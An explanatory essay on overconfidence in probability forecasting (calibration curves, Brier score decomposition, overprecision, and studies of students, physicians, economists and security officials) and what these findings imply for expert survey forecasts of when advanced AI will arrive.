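# Overconfidence in forecasting and what it means for estimates of when AI arrives

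## What overconfidence is and how it is measured

Overconfidence is the habit of being more certain than one's record justifies. People who say they are 90% certain of their answers tend to be right less than 90% of the time, and the ranges they give for quantities they do not know (the length of the Nile, the cost of a project) tend to be too narrow. Meteorologists have scored stated probabilities since at least 1950, and psychologists have since tested ordinary people and experts with quizzes. Their measures apply to any forecast that includes a probability, though it is harder to apply them to forecasts of when artificial intelligence will match human beings, because that event happens only once.

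### Forecasts of when AI arrives

An arrival forecast is a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches some defined level. Forecasters usually give a few years, each with a probability that AI will reach the level by then. The expert surveys that the research group AI Impacts has run since 2016 use high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which is reached when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Such machines only have to be feasible, even if nobody has yet put them to work. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that the researchers who answered in October 2023 put a 10% chance on HLMI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. In a later round, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026, the 50% year was 2042, according to a Hungarian press report,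 Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the more common and looser term, for AI that matches people across most intellectual work, so it needs a definition each time it is used. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines it as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert on the institute's panel gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming they do, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Without that assumption, the chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly 40% (80% × 50%), so the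 year by which it is more likely than not is some years after 2050.

Even HLMI has no fixed meaning. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* uses it for AIs better than humans at every cognitive task, which leaves out physical work. In the latest AI Impacts survey, the year with a 50% chance of arrival was 2098 when respondents were asked about all occupations instead of all tasks.

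### Calibration

Nobody can check a probability forecast from a single outcome. A probability is a degree of belief, and someone who gives a statement a 70% chance of being true also gives it a 30% chance of being false, so the forecast may still have been reasonable if the statement proves false. But *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) points out that a judge who gives 70% to 10,000 independent statements, of which only 25 prove true, is clearly wrong. This judge lacks calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them occur.

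A calibration curve shows the match as a graph. Lichtenstein and colleagues build one in four steps:

1. Collect many probability statements whose truth the experimenter knows or soon will know.
2. Sort them into bins, for example everything between 60% and 69%.
3. Work out the share of true statements in each bin.
4. Plot that share against the average probability stated in the bin.

A calibration plot shows how often events happened at each forecast probability. A calibrated forecaster's points fall on the diagonal, while an overconfident forecaster's points form a flatter line. For example, events the overconfident forecaster called 90% likely might happen perhaps 70% of the time, and events called 10% likely perhaps 30% of the time.

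Measuring overconfidence reliably takes many forecasts in each probability bin. If a forecaster gives 90% to each of ten independent events and only seven occur, the shortfall could be bad luck, because a perfectly calibrated forecaster would still see seven or fewer occur about 7% of the time. With 100 such events, a calibrated forecaster would see 70 or fewer occur less than once in a million times.

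Arrival forecasts are not independent of one another. Two thousand researchers who each name a year for HLMI are all answering the same question, so a single surprise could make most of them too early or too late together. Lichtenstein and colleagues warn of a milder version of this problem in the laboratory, where an experimenter who asks many people only a few questions may happen to pick ones that mislead nearly everyone, such as whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia. Adding respondents does not fix this problem, but asking more questions does.

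### The Brier score

The usual measure for comparing forecasters is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, and saying 50% every time scores 0.25.

For the ten events above, the squared error is (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 for each of the seven that occurred and 0.9² = 0.81 for each of the three that did not, which averages to 0.25. If the forecaster had said 70% for every event, the squared errors would have been 0.09 and 0.49, and the average 0.21. The difference of 0.04 is the square of the gap between the 90% stated and the 70% observed.

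The match holds in general. If an event has probability p and the forecaster states x, the expected score is

p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = (x − p)² + p(1 − p)

The forecaster cannot change the last term, and the squared error is zero only when x equals p. Forecasters therefore get their lowest expected score by stating exactly what they believe. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property strictly proper, and *On Comparing Probability Forecasters* (DeGroot and Fienberg, 1983) sets out the general theory. A score based on the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, without squaring, lacks this property, because a forecaster who believed 70% would do best to say 100%.

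In 1973 Allan Murphy, another meteorologist, divided the Brier score for a whole set of forecasts into three terms. For yes-or-no events, Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, writes the division as

Brier score = uncertainty + calibration term − resolution

Uncertainty is o(1 − o), where o is the base rate, the share of events in the set that occurred. It depends only on the events. The calibration term, which Murphy called "reliability", is the weighted average of the squared differences between each probability the forecaster used and the share of events that occurred when the forecaster used it. The weights are the number of forecasts made at each probability. Resolution is the same weighted average, but of the squared differences between those shares and the base rate. It is large when the events a forecaster calls likely happen much more often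 than the events he calls unlikely.

A forecaster who always forecasts the base rate has a calibration term of zero, the best possible value, and a resolution of zero, the worst. DeGroot and Fienberg call such a forecaster well calibrated but useless to anyone who already knows the base rate.

Suppose two forecasters assign probabilities to twenty events, ten of which occur. One forecaster knows only the base rate. The other can separate ten likelier events, seven of which occur, from ten less likely ones, three of which occur, but overstates the difference in probability between the two groups.

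| Forecast | Uncertainty | Calibration term | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% for all twenty | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 90% for ten, 10% for ten | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| 70% for ten, 30% for ten | 0.25 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.21 |

The informed forecaster who says 90% and 10% scores no better than the uninformed one, because overconfidence cancels the entire benefit of the information. Replacing 90% with 70% and 10% with 30% restores that benefit without any new knowledge. Siegert shows that the calibration term always equals the score of the stated forecasts minus the score of the recalibrated ones. Zhu and Ebert, who specialize in checking weather forecasts, note that statistical adjustment can in principle repair calibration afterwards but cannot improve resolution.

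Because the calibration term squares the gap between the forecast and the observed frequency, it does not on its own distinguish underconfidence from overconfidence. If events occur 70% of the time, a forecaster who gives them a 50% chance gets the same 0.04 as one who gives them 90%. Lichtenstein and colleagues made this criticism of every summary measure they reviewed. To tell the two apart, one has to look at the calibration curve or compare average confidence with the share of correct answers.

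### Ranges

A forecaster can predict a quantity such as a date by giving a range and a confidence level. The measure is then the hit rate, which is the share of ranges that contain the true value. About ninety of a hundred 90% ranges should contain the true value. Psychologists often ask for the two ends of the range separately, as fractiles. The forecaster sees a 1% chance that the true value is below the .01 fractile and a 1% chance that it is above the .99 fractile. Only 2% of true values should fall outside these two fractiles, but Lichtenstein and colleagues found that 20 to 50% did in the studies they reviewed.

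A forecaster can achieve a good hit rate by giving very wide ranges. Someone who says that AGI will arrive between next year and the year 3000 may well be right, but the forecast gives no useful information. A hit rate also doesn't distinguish true values that fall below the ranges from those that fall above. If 30 of 100 true values fall outside a forecaster's 90% ranges, 15 below and 15 above, the ranges are centered about right but too narrow. If all 30 fall above, the ranges are too low, and widening them evenly at both ends would be a poor way to correct them.

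Ranges and yes-or-no probabilities are two ways to express the same belief. Lichtenstein and colleagues note that any question about a quantity can be reworded as a question about a threshold, such as whether the population of Brazil exceeds 85 million. A distribution over AI arrival dates contains a probability of arrival by 2030, another by 2031, and so on. The continuous ranked probability score, which Siegert treats alongside the Brier score, scores the entire distribution by adding up the squared gaps between forecast and outcome at every possible threshold. These gaps are not independent, though, because a single arrival date decides the outcome at every threshold.

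### Three senses of overconfidence

*The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) distinguishes three errors that researchers have called overconfidence. Overestimation is thinking one's performance was better than it was, as when a student believes he answered five of ten quiz questions correctly but got only three right. Overplacement is rating oneself too highly against others, as when a student thinks her score is the best in the class but half the class beat her. Overprecision is excessive certainty that one's beliefs are accurate. Moore and Healy formally define it as a probability distribution narrower than reality warrants.

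The most common experiment in the field mixes two kinds of overconfidence, overestimation and overprecision. Participants choose between two answers to a question, such as whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, and state how sure they are of their choice. Participants who are too sure have both overestimated their performance on that item and been too precise, and researchers cannot use the data to separate the two.

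Moore and Healy gave 82 students eighteen quizzes of ten questions each and asked them to assign a probability to each of the eleven possible scores, both for themselves and for a randomly chosen earlier participant. On the hard quizzes, the students overestimated their own scores by 0.79 points on average but rated themselves too low relative to the other person. On the easy quizzes, they slightly underestimated their scores but rated themselves too high relative to the other person. They were overprecise at every level of difficulty. Ranges they held with 90.5% confidence contained the true score 73.1% of the time. These were students at one university answering trivia, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to other settings. But the pattern does show that evidence of people overrating themselves relative to others can't be used as evidence that their ranges are too narrow.

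Overprecision matters most for arrival dates, because an arrival forecast is a distribution and overprecision makes a distribution too narrow. Overestimation and overplacement can affect the forecast indirectly. A developer who overestimates how fast his team works will probably name too early a date, and a forecaster who thinks she has better judgment than her colleagues may ignore disagreement that should have widened her range.

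### Direction and width

An arrival forecast can be too early, too late, or too sure, meaning that its range of dates is too narrow. Suppose today's evidence, weighed perfectly, supports a 10% chance of AGI by 2030, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2070. Ruth gives 10% by 2037, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2043. Her middle date is right, but her 80% range covers six years instead of forty. Omar gives 10% by 2040, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2080. His range covers forty years, so he is as unsure as he should be, but each of his dates is ten years too late.

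Omar should move his whole distribution ten years earlier. Ruth should keep 2040 as her middle date but spread her probability over a wider range of dates. This makes a late arrival more likely on her forecast, but it also raises her chance of arrival by 2030 from almost nothing to 10%. Evidence that Ruth is overconfident is therefore no reason to think that AGI is further off than she says.

The arrival of AGI also wouldn't show which mistake each of them made. If it came in 2055, the date would fall outside Ruth's range and inside Omar's. People would probably conclude that she had leaned towards early dates, even though her middle date was the best anyone could have given. To tell the two mistakes apart, we need a series of forecasts from the same person on different questions, and we need to count how often the outcome falls above the range and how often it falls below.

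## How overconfident people and professionals have proved to be

### Answers people are certain of

Someone who says he is certain of an answer should never be wrong, and someone who gives odds of 1,000 to 1 should be wrong about once in a thousand answers. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested such claims in *Knowing with Certainty* (1977). Their participants chose answers to general-knowledge questions and stated how sure they were, as a probability or as odds. In both formats, they were wrong far too often when they claimed to be certain or nearly certain. They were also willing to bet money on their judgments, which suggests they meant the extreme figures they gave.

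*The Effects of Gender and Instructions on Calibration* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1981) tested whether people seem overconfident because they misunderstand the probability scale. The 71 participants answered 200 questions with two possible answers, such as whether the spleen filters blood or lymph. About half read the usual short instructions, and the others read three pages that explained calibration and compared a well-calibrated person's answers with a poorly calibrated person's. The longer instructions made no significant difference, and all but five participants were overconfident. Men got 66% right and were 76% confident on average, while women got 62% right and were 72% confident, so both were overconfident by ten percentage points. Men claimed complete certainty for 31% of their answers, and 84% of those were right. Women claimed it for 22%, and 81% of those were right.

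The result also depends little on who takes the quiz. Lichtenstein and colleagues plotted calibration curves for American military personnel studying intelligence, British undergraduates and the staff of a research institute in Oregon. The curves are similar, and all show gross overconfidence.

### Ranges that miss

People do worse when they have to state a range. The best-known experiment is one that Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa described in an unpublished paper of 1969. They asked students at Harvard Business School, all of whom knew the basics of decision analysis, to give ranges for ten unknown quantities. Different subgroups received different instructions for the outer limits of the range. Lichtenstein and colleagues report how often the true value fell outside them:

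| Outer limits requested | Number of ranges | Misses if calibrated | Actual misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 99% fractiles | 880 | 2% | 46% |
| 0.1% and 99.9% fractiles | 500 | 0.2% | 40% |
| Minimum and maximum possible values | 700 | 0% | 47% |
| "Astonishingly" low and high values | 700 | not defined | 38% |

The students whose ranges should have missed the true value once in 500 times missed nearly as often as those whose ranges should have missed once in 50. Almost half the true values fell outside the limits that the students described as the lowest and highest possible.

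The students Alpert and Raiffa tested next were overconfident about the middle of their distributions as well as the extremes. The middle half should have contained 50% of the true values but contained only 33 to 36%. Alpert and Raiffa also tried replacing some students' outer limits with new ones calculated from the middle of each distribution, but this didn't reduce the number of true values that fell outside them. A forecaster who gives a range of years for AGI may be too sure about both the most likely decade and the earliest and latest dates.

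These later groups received a report on their first ten ranges and a plea to spread their extreme values, and then gave ranges for ten new quantities. Misses fell from 39% to 23% in two of the groups and from 21% to 9% in the third. The lowest rate, 9%, was still more than four times the intended 2%.

A 1973 experiment by Thomas Brown suggests that people are overconfident even when the questions aren't obscure trivia. He asked 31 people to forecast 14 quantities and gave them extensive historical data on each. For the consumer price index in December 1970, for example, they saw every quarterly value from March 1962 to June 1970. Even so, 42% of the true values fell outside their 98% ranges. For eleven of the quantities, participants could have avoided every miss by using the lowest and highest historical values as their range. The other three had risen or fallen steadily, and the true value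 was close to any simple continuation of the trend. Lichtenstein and colleagues conclude that the participants must have put great weight on their own mistaken knowledge.

Gordon Pitz tested whether people state narrow ranges but privately hold wider ones. He asked six people to divide the possible values of a quantity into three parts that they considered equally likely, and a few days later he let them choose among bets on those parts. The middle parts were too narrow, so anyone who sensed this should have bet on the outer ones, but the participants strongly preferred the middle. Six people is a very small sample, but the result agrees with the 1977 finding that people will bet money on answers they are too sure of.

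Moore and Hale (2021), in *Comparing Measures of Overprecision*, call overprecision the most durable and pervasive form of overconfidence.

### The hard-easy effect

People are most overconfident on hard questions. Their overconfidence shrinks as questions get easier, and on very easy ones they are usually underconfident. Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect. Across 16 experiments that Lichtenstein and colleagues summarize, the share of right answers ranged from 43% to 92%, but average confidence ranged only from 65% to 86%. People noticed when a test was harder but did not lower their confidence enough.

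In the most extreme cases, people's confident answers were no more accurate than their doubtful ones. Participants in one experiment judged whether sketches had been drawn by European or Asian children, and got 53% right. In another, participants studied stock market charts and predicted whether each stock would be up or down three weeks later, and got 47% right. Both scores are about what guessing would produce.

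Early studies of the effect classed a question as hard if many participants got it wrong, then used the same wrong answers to show that participants were overconfident on hard questions. Bad luck on a question would therefore make it look hard and its respondents look overconfident. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?*, avoided this by fixing the difficulty beforehand. Most of their 500 questions asked which of two places had more people or which of two cities was farther from a third. They assumed that a question is harder when the two numbers being compared are closer together, and split the set into easy and hard halves at a ratio of 1.84 to 1. Participants got 81% of the easy half right and 58% of the hard half.

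The effect persisted, with untrained participants' average confidence differing by less than four points for every ten-point difference in accuracy between the two halves. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff estimate that these participants' average confidence would have matched their accuracy on a test where they got about 78% right. If the relationship is a straight line, a person who gets 60% right on a harder test will be about 71% confident on average. The 78% estimate comes from only twelve people, though an earlier study with other participants put the figure at about 80%.

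This matters for forecasts because even well-informed people would be right much less than 80% of the time on many questions about the future. Forecasters also can't easily correct for a question's difficulty. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff point out that people seem to have no sense of difficulty apart from how unsure they feel about the answer. Forecasters who feel too sure about hard questions therefore can't correct the error by consulting that feeling again.

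People are not always overconfident about the future, however. In the early 1970s Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked 150 Israeli students to estimate the probabilities of 15 possible outcomes of President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union, such as a meeting with Mao. The students' 1,921 answers were well calibrated, apart from a dip at 70% and errors at the two extremes. The students had no special training and were not experts in foreign affairs. But the 15 outcomes all came from two related diplomatic trips, so they provide only a few independent tests.

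There is less evidence on how difficulty affects overconfidence when people give ranges, and Lichtenstein and colleagues call it scattered. Pitz asked people to state a middle range that should have contained a third of the true values. The ranges contained 23% of the true values for the populations of countries, 27% for the heights of well-known buildings, and 47% for the ages of famous people. This pattern fits the hard-easy effect, since participants presumably knew most about famous people and least about populations.

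### Physicians and clinical psychologists

A task from their own field may test professionals more fairly than a quiz. In 1962 Stuart Oskamp gave 200 personality-test profiles of hospital patients to 28 psychology undergraduates, 23 trainees and 21 experienced clinical psychologists. They had to say whether each patient had been admitted for psychiatric or purely medical reasons, and how sure they were. All three groups were overconfident overall, the undergraduates most of all. But all three were underconfident on the profiles that a statistical rule had marked as easy, where 87% of answers were right and confidence averaged 83%, so the hard-easy effect appeared among the professionals too.

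In *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting* (2009, first published in 1981), Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead observed physicians treating outpatients who might have pneumonia. The physicians overestimated the probability that their patients had it, but they could tell which symptoms were more informative and appeared to use the disease's base rate correctly.

These physicians had some resolution but were poorly calibrated. Part of their error was overestimating the chance of pneumonia. A physician who says 60% when 30% of such patients have pneumonia has overestimated it, but 60% is not a very certain forecast. Physicians may have good reason to err in this direction, because missing a case of pneumonia can do more harm than an unnecessary X-ray. The study is therefore weaker evidence of excessive certainty than people often take it to be.

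### Financial officers and economists

The evidence on financial executives shows more clearly that people's ranges are too narrow. *Managerial Miscalibration*, by Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, uses more than 13,300 probability distributions for stock market returns, collected from executives over ten years. The executives' 80% ranges contained the actual return only 36% of the time. When uncertainty was high, they lowered the bottom of their ranges, but not enough, and their calibration was at its worst. Executives who were poorly calibrated about the market were also poorly calibrated about their own firms' prospects.

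Many executives forecast the same market return, so the 13,300 forecasts amount to far fewer independent tests. Still, the sample covers ten years and several different market conditions, and the gap between 80% and 36% is very large.

Financial officers also regularly learn how their forecasts turned out, unlike people who forecast the arrival of AGI. According to *The Persistence of Miscalibration*, a follow-up study, chief financial officers widen their ranges significantly after a return falls outside them. But the ranges remain too narrow, because people who are very sure of a belief change it only a little when they see new evidence.

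Economists have an even longer record. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's Survey of Professional Forecasters asks them every quarter for both best guesses and probabilities about inflation, growth and unemployment. Campbell and Moore, at UC Berkeley's business school, found that these economists were on average 53% confident in their predictions but right only 23% of the time.

The economists do much better over short periods. Marco Del Negro of the New York Fed compared their stated uncertainty with the size of their later errors, using forecasts from 1982 to 2022. He and his colleagues report on the bank's blog, Liberty Street Economics, that the two matched on average for forecasts up to a year ahead, but not for longer ones. Axios' *Forecasters get more overconfident the further into the future they look* (2024) attributes the finding to a failure to appreciate how much underlying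 conditions can change over a long period. Adam, Kuang and Xie (2025), in *Overconfidence in Private Information Explains Biases in Professional Forecasts*, attribute it instead to the economists trusting their private information too much.

A laboratory experiment had found the same pattern decades earlier. Thirty-two graduate students ran a simulated factory for 17 "days" and gave ranges for events one, two or three days ahead. Lichtenstein and colleagues report that the ranges missed 7% of the true values one day ahead, 24% two days ahead and 32% three days ahead. The students did not improve over the 17 days.

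If forecasters already understate their uncertainty two years ahead, a forecast that AGI will arrive in twenty years deserves particular suspicion. This is an extrapolation, because none of these studies covers a horizon of decades, and economists, unlike people forecasting AGI, predict quantities they have watched change many times before.

### Security officials and intelligence analysts

The largest recent study of professionals, Friedman's *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), analyzed 63,130 judgments by 1,894 national security officials, mostly military officers and civil servants attending advanced courses in Canada, the United States and Norway and at the NATO Defense College. When the officials gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true 58% of the time. Ninety-six percent of them would have scored better if they had made all their judgments less certain.

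The officials in Friedman's study showed similar biases whether the questions concerned the present or the future, and whether they answered in numbers or in words. This helps to answer the old objection to quizzes that judging facts differs from forecasting. However, one of his experiments showed that the officials were especially prone to false positives, meaning they too readily accepted statements as true. Some of the gap between 90% and 58% may therefore come from a tendency to say "yes" rather than from general overconfidence.

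Analysts in a Canadian government intelligence unit were well calibrated, and where their probabilities were off, they were usually too cautious rather than overconfident. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, collected 1,514 forecasts with numerical probabilities from reports the unit wrote between 2005 and 2011. Subject experts later determined what had happened. The analysts had put the outcome on the correct side of 50% in 94% of cases. Events they thought likely happened more often than they had predicted, and events they thought unlikely happened less often.

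Mandel and Barnes tried moving the forecasts closer to 0% or 100%, for example by replacing 75% with 90%. This cut the typical gap between stated probability and observed frequency from 12.7 points to 4.6. They chose and tested the adjustment on the same forecasts, so it would probably work somewhat less well on new ones.

High accuracy explains part of the analysts' underconfidence. In the magazine Policy Options, the researchers note that people who are right most of the time have little room to be overconfident. But the analysts were more underconfident on forecasts that experts rated as harder, the reverse of the usual hard-easy effect. They were also more underconfident on forecasts that mattered more to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes suggest that the analysts were following a professional norm against overstatement, which should have the most force when a question is difficult or important.

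The researchers left out about a fifth of the numerical forecasts because the outcome was unclear. When they counted these as partly right or as coin tosses, the Brier score rose from 0.074 to 0.090, which is still very good. A larger follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, examined 2,013 forecasts that analysts expressed in words such as "likely". It again found good calibration and underconfidence.

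Friedman's much larger sample doesn't show that the Canadian unit was a fluke, because the two studies measured different things. Friedman recorded quick, intuitive answers to a survey, while Mandel and Barnes studied carefully considered forecasts that analysts had written for policymakers. Results for other intelligence work are mixed. According to Friedman, 199 American judgments about nuclear proliferation were quite overconfident at first but improved over time, and another set of 99 American forecasts was overconfident on some subjects and underconfident on others. So professionals working in an institution can avoid overconfidence in their forecasts, but not reliably.

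### The form of the question and the knowledge of the forecaster

Ranges may look so bad partly because of how researchers ask for them. David Seaver, Detlof von Winterfeldt and Ward Edwards asked several small groups of students about the same 20 quantities. One group gave values for set probabilities, including the value that the truth had only a 1% chance of exceeding. Another group received five values for each quantity and gave probabilities for them, such as the chance that Canada had more than 25 million people in 1973. Lichtenstein and colleagues report that 34% of the true values fell outside the first group's 98% ranges, compared with 5% for the second group.

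On this evidence, asking forecasters for the chance of AGI by 2050 should produce wider distributions than asking them for the year by which AGI has a 90% chance of arriving. However, each of Seaver's groups had only seven to nine members, and the experimenters may have hinted at the true answers through the values they chose. A comparison among nine weather forecasters found the opposite, though weather forecasters are unusually well calibrated.

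Even so, in most of the evidence people are less overconfident about yes-or-no judgments than about ranges. The 1981 quiz participants were wrong on 16 to 19% of the answers they called certain. People asked for 98% ranges, which should miss only 2% of the time, typically missed 20 to 50% of the time.

Knowing more about a subject does not close the gap between confidence and accuracy. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff gave psychology graduate students 50 questions on psychology and 50 on general knowledge. The students got 76% of each set right and were no better calibrated on psychology. Friedman found that security officials were about as overconfident as members of the public who took identical surveys online. Among the Canadian analysts, Mandel and Barnes found that senior staff had better resolution than junior staff but were equally underconfident.

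Knowing about overconfidence changes people's answers, though not always for the better. In their 1980 experiment, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff also tested eight people who had read the research on calibration, including themselves. The eight got 75% of the answers right but were only 68% confident on average, and every one was underconfident. They had read about the hard-easy effect, yet their confidence changed by only six points for every ten-point change in accuracy.

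## What makes judgments overconfident

Psychologists have proposed many causes of overconfidence, and Sieck (2007) notes that their explanations differ considerably. Some explain why people are too sure of an answer they have chosen, and others explain why the ranges they estimate are too narrow. Moore and Healy point out that researchers routinely assume all kinds of overconfidence have the same causes, though they may not. Several psychologists also argue that much of the overconfidence in quizzes comes from how researchers pick questions and analyze answers, which would leave less overconfidence to explain.

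### One-sided search for reasons

Someone asked whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome may lean towards Rome at once, then search his memory for facts that support that answer. If he finds several, he feels sure, even though he never looked for facts that favor India. In *Reasons for Confidence* (1980), Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff tested whether this habit produces overconfidence.

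In their first experiment, 73 volunteers answered ten questions in the usual way and ten more with a table to fill in. In the table, they wrote down every reason they could think of for and against each of the two possible answers, and rated each reason's strength from 1 to 7. They then chose an answer and gave a probability. Their calibration was markedly better on the questions with the table, and most of the remaining overconfidence was in answers they gave a probability of 90% or more.

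The researchers also used the tables to see which reasons went with high confidence. Confidence correlated at 0.66 with the strength of the first reason for the chosen answer and at 0.39 with the strength of the first reason against the rejected one. It had almost no correlation with the strength of reasons against the chosen answer or for the rejected one, so participants who had written down a strong objection to their answer were about as sure of it as those who had written down a weak one.

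In the second experiment, 200 volunteers chose an answer and then wrote one reason that supported it, one that contradicted it, or one of each. Writing a supporting reason made no difference, presumably because people think of supporting reasons anyway. Writing a contradicting reason improved calibration, though less than the full table had. Extra effort can't explain the improvement, since writing a supporting reason takes effort too. The participants found the task hard, and the researchers excluded 11 of the 66 people in the contradicting group for writing only or mostly supporting reasons.

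The group that wrote one supporting and one contradicting reason did not improve significantly, which Koriat and colleagues had not expected. Many of that group's contradicting reasons merely qualified the supporting ones. Oddly, looking for objections reduced overconfidence even though the strength of the objections was unrelated to confidence. The researchers suggest that the search makes people less sure of all their answers, but that people still use the supporting reasons to decide which answers they are most sure of.

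If people mostly gather reasons for what they already think, more information should raise their confidence faster than their accuracy. Plous's *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* describes a 1965 experiment by Stuart Oskamp with that result. Eight clinical psychologists and 24 students read a patient's case history in four parts and answered the same multiple-choice questions about him after each part. After the first part, they were 33% confident on average and got 26% of the questions right, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. Their confidence rose as they read on, but their accuracy didn't rise significantly. By the end, more than 90% of them were overconfident.

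Collecting reasons for the date she started with would make a forecaster too sure of it, whatever the date. After years of this, someone who expects AGI by 2032 will have many reasons for that view, and so will someone who expects it after 2100.

### Striking evidence and plentiful evidence

In *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence* (1992), Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky proposed that people form an impression from the strength of the evidence and adjust it too little for the evidence's weight. In a letter of recommendation, strength is how warm the praise is and weight is how credible the writer is, so a glowing letter from someone who hardly knows the candidate has high strength but low weight. If they are right, people should be overconfident when evidence is striking but scarce, and underconfident when it is plentiful but undramatic.

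An earlier manuscript of the work, which accompanies a technical report by Tversky (1990), *Decision Under Conflict*, describes several experiments with coins. In one of them, 16 Stanford students imagined a coin that lands on one side three times out of five when someone spins it, but they did not know which side. They saw the results of between 3 and 33 spins and gave the probability that the coin favored heads. Each head multiplies the odds in favor of heads by 1.5 (0.6 ÷ 0.4), and each tail divides them by 1.5. The correct odds are therefore 1.5 to the power of heads minus tails, and only that difference matters. In these four samples it is always five:

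| Heads and tails | Share of heads | Correct probability | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 0 | 100% | 88% | 92.5% |
| 7 and 2 | 78% | 88% | 77% |
| 11 and 6 | 65% | 88% | 64.5% |
| 19 and 14 | 58% | 88% | 60% |

The students' answers followed the share of heads, although all four samples support heads equally well. Across all twelve samples, the share of heads had nearly six times as much influence as the number of spins, though the two should have counted equally. But the students were only slightly overconfident about the short, one-sided samples and far too unsure about the long ones, so neglect of weight causes underconfidence as much as overconfidence.

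People neglect base rates in a similar way. Another 40 students judged coins from a set in which only one in ten favored heads. After seeing eight heads in ten spins, they should have put the chance that the coin favored heads at 55%, but their median answer was 80%. When nine in ten coins favored heads and the spins gave five heads and five tails, the correct answer was 90%, but the median was 60%.

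People also pay little attention to how well the evidence fits the alternative. In another experiment, 50 students saw seven heads in twelve spins and estimated the probability that the coin was of a type that lands heads 60% of the time. When the only other type landed heads half the time, the correct probability was 54%, and the students' median estimate was 55%. When the other type landed heads a quarter of the time, the correct probability was 95%, but the median rose only to 65%.

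Tversky and Griffin also compared two kinds of real-world prediction. They asked 111 undergraduates about twelve events in the following two weeks, such as whether the San Francisco 49ers would win or tie their next two games. The students were 77% confident on average and right 62% of the time. Another 60 students predicted how they would answer a poll on social and political questions later in the term. They were 81% confident and right 87% of the time. Tversky and Griffin's account predicts this underconfidence because people know a great deal about their own opinions. It also predicts that forecasters will be overconfident about when AI arrives if they rely on a steep trend that covers only a few years.

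### Spread from a few remembered cases

People could produce ranges that are much too narrow without any bias in how they search for or weigh evidence. Juslin, Winman and Hansson (2007), in *The naïve intuitive statistician*, argue that people describe the cases they remember accurately, but treat those few cases as if they were the whole population. An earlier paper by the same psychologists, Hansson, Juslin and Winman (2003), *Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration*, sets out the process for someone who has to give a range for the population of Burma:

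1. She recalls something about Burma that places it in a group, for example that it is in Asia.
2. She recalls a few other Asian countries whose populations she knows.
3. She takes the spread of those populations as the spread for all Asian countries, and reads her range off it.

Suppose she remembers four countries and gives the smallest and largest of their populations as her range, believing that Burma's must lie between them. If Burma and the other four are all random draws from the same group, each of the five is equally likely to be the largest. Burma therefore has a one in five chance of being above the range, and for the same reason a one in five chance of being below it. The range contains Burma's population only 60% of the time. With n remembered cases, the probability is

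1 − 2/(n + 1) = (n − 1)/(n + 1)

She would need 19 cases for the range to hold 90% of the time, and 99 cases for 98%.

The members of a small sample usually lie closer together than those of the whole population, and the sample as a whole may sit too high or too low. Hansson and colleagues calculated that with four cases, the middle half of the sample contains only 39% of the population even if its center is exactly right. Allowing for errors in the center lowers the figure to 34%. They also simulated the process with the 188 countries in a United Nations database. With three remembered countries, ranges that should always have contained the true value did so about half the time, in line with their formula.

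The same process causes far less overconfidence when a person judges a range that somebody else has set. If one of the four countries she remembers falls inside the range, she says 25%. Such answers vary a lot but are about right on average. The theory therefore predicts that people will be very overconfident when they produce ranges themselves and nearly calibrated when they assign probabilities to ranges they are given.

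Hansson and colleagues tested this on 40 undergraduates. Twenty of them each produced 120 ranges for the populations of randomly chosen countries. The other twenty saw those ranges and gave the probability that each contained the true figure. The second group was significantly less overconfident about the same ranges, but when its members then produced ranges themselves, they became about as overconfident as the first group. When judging, they were still overconfident by about ten percentage points, where the theory predicts almost none. The researchers suggest that both groups tended to remember the same countries, so a sample that misled the person producing a range also misled the person judging it.

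Hansson and colleagues cite evidence that experts often give better-calibrated ranges, but other studies have found little or no benefit from knowledge of the subject. Memory may explain why knowledge doesn't always help, because an expert who knows hundreds of cases can still keep only a few in mind at once. Lindskog, Winman and Juslin (2013) ran four experiments on how people guess a single value from a distribution they have learned. The results better fit a model in which people draw a small sample when asked, limited by short-term memory, than one in which they have already learned the shape of the whole distribution. Some participants guessed values they had shown they knew were the least likely. Juslin reports that the sampling theory also correctly predicted how overconfidence relates to working memory and to aging.

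Someone forecasting when AI will arrive might recall how long four earlier technologies took to go from first demonstration to wide use. The range from the shortest to the longest of those times would have at most a 60% chance of containing the time AI takes, since it is doubtful that AI belongs to the same group. The forecast's earliest and latest dates would both be too close to the middle.

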